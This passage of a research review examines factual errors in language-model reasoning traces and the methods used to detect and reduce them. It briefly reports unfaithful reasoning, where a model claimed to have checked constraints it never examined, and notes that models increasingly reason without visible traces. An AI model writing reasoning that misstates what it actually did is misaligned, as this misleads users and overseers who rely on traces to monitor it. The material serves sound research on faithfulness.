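The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Replacing its internal values produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time in chains of two lookups but 29.7% in chains of six.

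This is good evidence that a written step can cause an answer, but the conditions favoured that result. The models could not guess the answers in advance, so there was no prior answer for the written steps to justify. The prompt also supplied every fact, whereas a retrieved-knowledge error depends on a fact that the model supplied itself.

### Correcting a recalled fact

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, came closer to testing which of the two explanations is right. They asked DeepSeek-R1 about the technical standards of the internet, which are set out in numbered documents, so anyone can check the answers. In 40 traces with false statements, they inserted a correction before, at or after the first false statement. A smaller version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, continued each trace from the correction, and human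 experts judged the results.

The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the wrong outcomes became right. Taken alone, these figures seem to suggest that the stated fact only justifies the wrong answer, since the model usually accepted the correct fact and still answered wrongly.

The traces suggest that many of the failures happened because the model couldn't recall the fact it needed. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to say which older standard RFC 3866 replaced. It wrongly recalled that RFC 3866 was about email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory system, and concluded that the standard had replaced nothing. Correcting the subject wouldn't identify the older standard, so the model could accept the correction and still have to guess.

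Wrong answers to properly worded questions had an average of 6.7 false claims in their traces, so correcting the first could leave several others in place. In some cases the model rejected the correction and then produced new errors. The study counted an outcome as wrong if the final answer contained any factual error, which is a strict standard for a long answer. Some of the questions also had false statements planted in them, so errors that came from those statements didn't begin with recall.

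We can't calculate the effect of the corrections from the 22.5% without knowing how often the smaller model would have reached the right answer from an uncorrected trace. Early corrections did change the reasoning that followed more than late ones did, which fits the idea that false facts mislead the model as it reasons. Lu and colleagues also inserted false statements into 30 sound traces. In one example, the false statement spread to the final answer. In another, the model dropped it after a few steps, and in a third, the model rejected it immediately.

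*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a better design for tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into an answer, as when a grader adds up the scores on a rubric. Researchers correct a wrong intermediate result in some trials and insert a deliberately altered one in others. The altered results matter because a model might follow a correction only because it already leaned towards the right answer. If it also follows an altered result to the wrong answer, it is relying on what the trace contains. Researchers could make the same two kinds of edit to recalled facts, for example by giving *The Great Hunt* 600 pages in one copy of a trace and 900 in another.

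### Right answers with faulty steps

If a model reaches the right answer through steps that don't support it, something else must have contributed to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases of this in 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded, correctly, that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Remembering the published solution can't explain all such shortcuts, because the researchers also found them on an exam released after the models' training data ended. The model may have guessed correctly or done some of the work without writing it down. Models that wrote a long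 reasoning trace took these shortcuts less often.

A false fact can also lead to the right answer by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133, died before Zhao E, a Chinese woman of the Han dynasty. In one trace, GPT-4o gave Zhao E's death as 1131, about a thousand years too late. It answered no, which was correct and followed from the false date. This trace may be entirely faithful, so a faulty step before a right answer doesn't always mean that the step only justified the answer.

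*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faulty reasoning steps come from uncertainty about the answer. It gave four models the correct answer to see whether their reasoning improved. When the models looked for mistakes in existing solutions, having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. When they wrote their own reasoning, quality scores rose for all four on one question set, CosmosQA, but didn't change consistently on two others.

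Ling and colleagues conclude that the faults lie in the structure of the reasoning. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because finding mistakes in someone else's solution is a different skill from avoiding them, and automatic scores may miss a small improvement. But the result does show that a model can give the right answer and still justify it badly.

### Which questions favour which explanation?

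A written fact is most likely to cause the answer when the model can't guess the answer without it. Chains of lookups are the clearest example. The same is probably true of open questions with many possible answers, because a vague preference for "yes" doesn't help the model choose one name out of thousands.

The stated fact is more likely to only justify the wrong answer when there are few possible answers and something besides the facts favours one of them. This influence might be a user's opinion, the wording of a yes-or-no question, or a familiar routine, as when models claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. Justification is also the natural explanation when a model has to answer before explaining.

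Whether a stated fact only justifies the answer also depends on how sure the model is. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful traces are more common on questions where the model's belief is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had learned little about *Puratchikkaaran* and could make up whatever date the comparison seemed to need. The paper also found that when a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, it is mostly on questions where its belief is strong. An unchanged answer may therefore be a poor sign that the trace is only a justification, since a model that has learned an answer well may also have learned the real reasons for it.

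Both explanations can also be true of the same trace. A model that leans slightly towards "yes" may be more likely to recall a date that supports it, and writing that date may then make the model commit to "yes". In that case, correcting the date would change some answers but not others, and the share that changed would measure how much the date had contributed.

These tests work only on facts that a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

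## How can these errors be found and reduced?

Automatic checkers catch many errors in reasoning traces, but they also flag many sound sentences and can miss a misapplied fact because the fact itself is true. Researchers have also tried to prevent errors, during training and while a model answers. The published gains are mostly modest and come largely from small models.

### Checking each step against the web

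*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a system that checks a reasoning trace in three stages. First, a language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those with a checkable claim, and records which earlier sentences each one depends on. Next, a fact-checking tool turns each claim into search queries and compares the claim with the results. Finally, a language model translates the steps into formal logic, and the program Z3 tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

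In the paper's example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992. The telescope launched in 1990, so a search should refute the date. The logic check should pass the subtraction because it follows from the stated date. The record of dependencies then connects the false date to the wrong answer.

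But the record is only a language model's reading of the text, so it can't prove that the false date caused the error.

The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. At those rates, if nine of the roughly 90 checkable sentences in an average trace contained errors, it would flag about 24 sentences, and only about seven of those flags would be correct. GPT-5, asked whether each sentence was wrong, found fewer errors (65.8%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43.2%). GPT-5's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and with a different prompt it found only 4.1% of the errors.

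Some of ReasonDiag's false alarms are deliberate. It flags a claim if the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, on the assumption that a missed error harms the user more than a needless check. This rule tends to flag true but obscure facts. Users who tried the system asked for separate labels for missing and contradicting evidence, which would help with this problem. The scores also cover mistakes of calculation and logic, so they don't show how well the search stage finds false recall.

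### True facts that pass the check

A fact-check would catch the error in only one of the two faulty traces about the basketball player who called for the screen. That trace contains the claim that every screen in basketball is a foul, which a search for the rules would refute because they allow legal screens. The other trace contains the claims that a screen in American football is a short pass to a receiver behind blockers, and that basketball has no such play. Any football glossary confirms the first claim, and the second is true of the pass, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either.

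It might still catch the second statement by accident. If it shortened "no such play" to "no screen" in the search query, the results would contradict the claim.

A strict logic check is more likely to catch this error. The conclusion follows only if the sentence uses "screen" in its football sense, and the trace never states that assumption. ReasonDiag's logic stage flags any unstated assumption. But most assumptions in ordinary reasoning are unstated, so the user would get the same warning for a harmless gap as for the one that made the answer wrong.

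A minimal pair can test whether a model uses the right fact. Changing "basketball player" to "tennis player" changes the correct verdict from plausible to implausible. A model that recalls a fact about football will probably reject both sentences, and a model that accepts any sentence about sports will accept both. Only a model that uses the right fact can be expected to judge both correctly and consistently, which is why the car wash studies scored both versions of each question together.

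Writing the second version of a pair requires knowing which fact decides the case, so pairs are better for testing a model in advance than for checking its answer to a new question. A failed pair also doesn't identify the faulty sentence, and the trace about fouls would probably fail this pair too. The two methods are more informative together. If every statement in a trace passes a fact-check but the model fails the pair, the likely causes are a misapplied fact or a bad inference.

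### Models as judges of reasoning

A language model can also read the trace and point out the errors without searching, which takes fewer resources. He, Li and colleagues built DeltaBench to measure how well this works (*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, 2025). It contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models, which cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided the traces into sections, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked the faulty ones.

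The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57.2% of the faulty sections, and 37.4% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models had no advantage. On a combined score, GPT-4 Turbo reached 40.8%, DeepSeek-R1 28.4% and o1-preview 27.0%. All the judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

The pattern of failures may have stayed accurate for longer than the scores. Judges did worse on longer traces, and worse on their own traces than on those of other models, by 36% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's errors may be harder for any judge to spot, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other two models that wrote traces also did worse on their own. A model that recalled a fact wrongly while reasoning may well recall it wrongly again while judging.

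One way to avoid this is to hide the trace from the judge. Without searching the web, a checker could turn each stated fact into a separate question, as Hu and colleagues did with false steps, and flag any answer that doesn't match the trace. It would miss knowledge gaps, and their test doesn't show how often it would flag correct statements.

DeltaBench, by He and colleagues, also illustrates how hard it is to count recall errors. It sorts errors into 23 types. "Knowledge errors", which cover wrong facts, theorems and definitions, made up 17.3% of the errors in physics, chemistry and biology. But "conceptual misunderstanding", "premise error" and "hallucination" are separate types in other groups. An annotator could file the claim that every screen is a foul under at least three of the 23 types, and might call the football trace a premise error.

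The judges were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors, or poor choices of method. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Judges may therefore struggle to catch mental set, since applying a familiar method to a changed problem would count as a strategy error.

Developers also train specialised models, called process reward models, to score each step of a trace. The best of the six tested had seven billion weights and scored 29.2%, higher than a 72-billion-weight model from the same family. The section it rated lowest was faulty in about half of the traces.

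### Inferring which steps are true

A judge that reads one sentence at a time ignores a useful clue, which is where the reasoning ends up. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, label all the steps of a trace together and use the correct answer as evidence. Let x be the question, z the trace, y* the correct answer, and v a list that marks each step true or false. The score of a list is

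R(v) = P(v | x, z) × P(y* | x, z, v)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer given the labeled steps. In the Hubble example, labeling "1992" as false should make the correct answer, 35, more probable.

A trace with 20 steps has more than a million possible lists, so the method searches. It starts from a reasonable guess, flips one label at random, and accepts the new list v′ with probability

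min(1, [R(v′) / R(v)]^β)

The search always keeps a flip that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. Keeping some flips that lower the score helps the search escape from a poor list that no single flip would improve. The exponent β can grow during the search, so that these flips become less and less likely to stay.

With four small Qwen and Llama models, the search labelled 91–96% of steps correctly on artificial logic puzzles, 84–94% on common-sense questions and 61–75% on school mathematics. When asked directly for the labels, again with the correct answer supplied, the same models never got more than 70% right.

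The search requires the correct answer, so it cannot be used on new questions. Kim and colleagues therefore used the labels from the search to train a second model that takes only the question and the trace as input. On the longest puzzles, the trained version of Qwen3-8B labelled 95.5% of steps correctly. Reversing the statements it marked as false raised the share of correct final answers from 52% to 81%.

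Those puzzles are very different from questions that depend on recalled facts. They use invented categories, as in "every impus is temperate", and the researchers created the errors by reversing true statements. The common-sense questions are closer, but the researchers also corrupted sound reasoning traces on purpose for these, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from deliberate errors. An inserted "not" may be much easier to notice than a plausible wrong date.

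Using the answer could also confuse whether a statement is true with whether it is useful. Marking a true but misapplied fact as "false" might make the correct answer more probable. The label would be wrong, though it would help someone looking for the cause of an error. Conversely, a false statement could pass if it happened to support the right answer, as when GPT-4o misdated a death by a thousand years and still put the two people in the right order. The first factor in the formula makes both mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

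### Training on agreement between traces

In the mathematics test by Hu and colleagues, about 70% of the wrong answers came from false steps that the model got right when asked about them separately. If a model usually gets a fact right, an occasional slip should conflict with its other attempts at the same problem. Their training method uses this disagreement as a signal, so it needs no outside source of facts.

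It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several traces for each problem, eight in this study, and each trace earns a reward R for its final answer. The advantage of trace i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of the eight traces reach the correct answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every step in a trace has the same advantage, so training reinforces a false statement in a correct trace as much as a true one.

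The new method adjusts the advantage for each step:

1. The model compares step k with every other trace j. The comparison cₖⱼ is +1 if the other trace supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither.
2. The step's agreement score is a weighted sum, rₖ = Σ αⱼcₖⱼ. The weight αⱼ is 0.8 if trace j reached the correct answer and 0.2 if it did not.
3. The score becomes a multiplier, wₖ = 1 ± 0.05 × (rₖ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r, which must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The sign is plus in traces with a positive advantage and minus in traces with a negative one.
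4. The step's new advantage is Aᵢ × wₖ.

For example, one of the two correct traces might contain a false step. If the other correct trace contradicts the step, two wrong traces support it and the rest do neither, then r = −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.4. If this is two standard deviations below the average for the trace, the multiplier is 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9, and the step's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.56. In a wrong trace, a step equally far below average would have a multiplier of 1.1, so its advantage would go from −0.58 to about −0.64.

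In this example, a false step in a correct trace is therefore still encouraged, only 10% less than without the adjustment. Strengthening the adjustment by raising the factor from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered one model's accuracy on all four mathematics tests.

### How much the training helped

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics tests and three tests of factual accuracy. The table gives the average over all seven. For the "fact-check rewards" column, they reran a 2025 method by Li and Ng that scores steps against external knowledge.

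| Model | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Fact-check rewards | Agreement between traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.85 | 43.77 | 43.85 | 47.26 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.75 | 64.27 | 63.09 | 65.99 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 37.00 | 43.25 | 43.62 | 45.51 |

The method's gains over ordinary GRPO are 3.49, 1.72 and 2.26 points. The paper's headline gains of 1.80, 1.01 and 1.50 points are smaller because they are measured against the strongest competing method. About 2.4 of the 3.49 points come from one small test, the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, where Qwen3-4B-Base went from solving 8 problems to solving 13.

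The three factual tests matter more for recalled knowledge. On these, agreement training improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by between 0.9 and 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO.

The researchers classified the model's errors again after training. Context-sensitive factual errors fell from 22.76% of all problems to 16.90%, while knowledge gaps barely changed (3.80% to 3.18%). This is the pattern the method should produce, but the researchers compared the trained model only with the model before any of this training. They didn't classify the errors of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Rewarding correct answers could have produced much of the drop even without the agreement scores.

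Comparing traces made each training step 43% to 46% slower, and some of the comparisons were wrong. Judged against GPT-4.1's verdicts, 76% of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reported were real, as were 71% of those the base model reported.

### When every trace makes the same mistake

Checking agreement between samples can't reveal an error they all share. If all eight traces contain the false claim that every basketball screen is a foul, the claim gets a high agreement score because each trace matches the other seven. If all eight also reach the wrong answer, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If some traces reach the correct answer despite the false claim, training reinforces the claim in those traces.

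Knowledge overshadowing is likely to cause this kind of error, because the model tends to give the common fact in most attempts. TruthfulQA, one of the three factual tests, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so shared mistakes should be frequent. Agreement training added only 0.9 points on this test for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

If the model never learned a fact, it may invent a different one each time. The traces then disagree, and training can discourage the inventions, but it can't supply the missing fact. Comparing traces can also miss a misapplied fact. For example, a statement about screens in American football doesn't contradict a trace that defines the basketball screen, so the comparison should come out neutral.

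### Rewards from outside evidence

External knowledge can expose a falsehood that every trace repeats, which is the main attraction of Li and Ng's method. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the method did better than agreement training for both Qwen models (73.42 against 71.12 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct) but worse for the Llama model. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 5.4 points lower with the method than with ordinary GRPO. These figures come from a rival team's rerun on small models, so they may understate how well the method can perform.

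Hu and colleagues mention two other recent approaches, RLFH and TruthRL. RLFH breaks a response into single claims and turns the verdict on each claim into a reward. TruthRL distinguishes correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. Suppose these receive rewards of +1, −1 and 0, and the model has a probability p of guessing correctly. The average reward for a guess is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for expressing uncertainty only if p is above 50%. A reward of this kind can reduce hallucinated facts by teaching a model to decline to answer, without improving what it can recall.

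Rewarding true statements has the same weakness as other fact-checks, because a true but misapplied fact would still earn the reward. The usual reward for a correct final answer at least counts against the whole trace when a misapplied fact makes the answer wrong. Misapplied facts would lead to wrong answers more often if the training questions included minimal pairs, since a model that ignored the decisive fact would then get one of the two versions wrong.

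### Choosing between traces

Fact-checks can also help without training if a system samples several traces and keeps one whose facts are correct. Gekhman and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating this selection on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash that they had already checked.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
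| Only those whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, about two-thirds of the gain came from preferring traces that recall any facts at all, which a system can do without looking anything up. Checking the facts added only 1.1 points there and 1.4 points on EntityQuestions.

This gain is small for a method that needs a web search for every fact in every trace. A system that can search could look up the answer directly, which would usually be simpler. The researchers suggest using the selection as a source of training rewards, which is more promising because the searches would be finished before anyone used the model.

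### Subtracting the common answer

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses its next word. Zhang and colleagues designed a version for knowledge overshadowing, in which a model ignores one of the conditions in the prompt. They first look for the ignored condition by deleting the prompt's words one at a time. If deleting a word hardly changes the predictions, the model was probably ignoring that word.

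The method then compares the full prompt x with the shortened prompt x′. In simplified form, each candidate word y gets the score

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

One model, asked for a famous singer in North Korea, answered Kim Jong Un. In an invented example, Kim's probability is 30% with the word "singer" in the prompt and 40% without it, while a real singer's is 5% with the word and 0.5% without it. The method scores each name by the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. Kim scores log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 and the singer scores log(0.05/0.005) = 2.30, so the method picks the singer. It considers only words that were already fairly probable, because otherwise a nonsense word could get the highest score if its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

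In the 2024 tests, this reduced hallucination rates by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms, but the remaining rates were often high. In the best case, the rate for Phi-2 on questions about dates fell from 23.1% to 14.0%. On questions about celebrities, the rate fell from 80.6% to 65.3% for Mistral-7B and from 86.1% to 76.4% for Llama-2-13B. Step-by-step prompting lowered the rate for Mistral-7B only to 78.5% and raised it slightly for Llama-2-13B.

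In the 2025 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues mask words instead of deleting them, and report gains of 27.9% on a set of overshadowing questions, 13.1% on MemoTrap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap. MemoTrap tests whether a model can avoid completing a familiar phrase with its usual ending, and NQ-Swap tests whether it follows a supplied passage that conflicts with its memory. The gains on these two tests suggest that the method helps with misapplied knowledge as well as with confused facts.

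This method can only amplify what the prompt already contains, and it may amplify it too much. The car wash measurements by Li and colleagues allow a rough check. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by 8.4 for the coffee shop and by 4.9 for the car wash. Subtracting the coffee shop figure from the car wash figure gives −3.5, which correctly favours driving to the car wash. But the same subtraction would favour driving for any errand that scored below the coffee shop, including errands that don't need the car.

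### Looking the fact up

A search tool addresses the cause of these errors, because the model can look facts up instead of recalling them. It works best when the model can identify which facts it lacks. Extra thinking helped GPT-5 mini more when it could search.

Whether a search corrects a misapplied fact depends largely on the query. A model that has already interpreted a question as being about American football may search for "screen pass" and find an accurate page about the wrong sport. Searching for the whole phrase, including "basketball player", would be more likely to correct the mistake. In the car wash question, the model has no obvious reason to search, since it isn't missing any facts.

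In the studies of Korean exam questions and everyday errands, models usually answered correctly once the prompt stated the relevant fact. The right information can therefore correct a misapplied fact, which gives some idea of how much a perfect search could help. But the researchers knew which fact was decisive, whereas a model with a search tool has to work that out. A fairer test of search would run minimal pairs with and without it and record what the model looked up.

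Search also introduces a risk, since the pages it finds may be wrong or out of date. Even when a page is correct, a model can override it with something it remembers, which is the failure that NQ-Swap measures.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web check of each step | A written trace and a search tool | Dozens of checks per long trace, many false alarms | Misapplied facts |
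| Model as judge | A second model, preferably a different one | One reading of the trace | Errors that the judge shares |
| Inferred labels | Known answers and access to probabilities | Up to 200 search rounds per trace before training | Falsehoods that support the right answer |
| Minimal pairs | Someone who knows the decisive fact | Writing and validating the pairs | Which sentence went wrong |
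| Agreement training | Problems with known answers | 43–46% more time per training step | Errors that every trace shares |
| Fact-check rewards | A source of reliable facts | Checking claims throughout training | Misapplied facts |
| Trace selection | Several traces and a checker | Many searches for each question | Questions with no sound trace |
| Contrastive decoding | Access to word probabilities | Extra runs on altered prompts | Conditions that the prompt leaves out |
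| Search while answering | A search tool | Slower answers | Facts that the model doesn't think to look up |

Which methods someone can use depends mostly on their access to the model. Developers can use all of them, though training is done once, whereas checks at answering time must be run for every question. Someone using a commercial chatbot can't retrain the model and usually can't get the full word probabilities. If the provider hides the trace, they can't use the first two methods either, except to check whatever explanation the model gives. They can still look up the decisive fact, ask about it in a fresh conversation, or change one detail of the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. Changing a detail is the most useful check for a misapplied fact, because the other two would only confirm that the fact is true.
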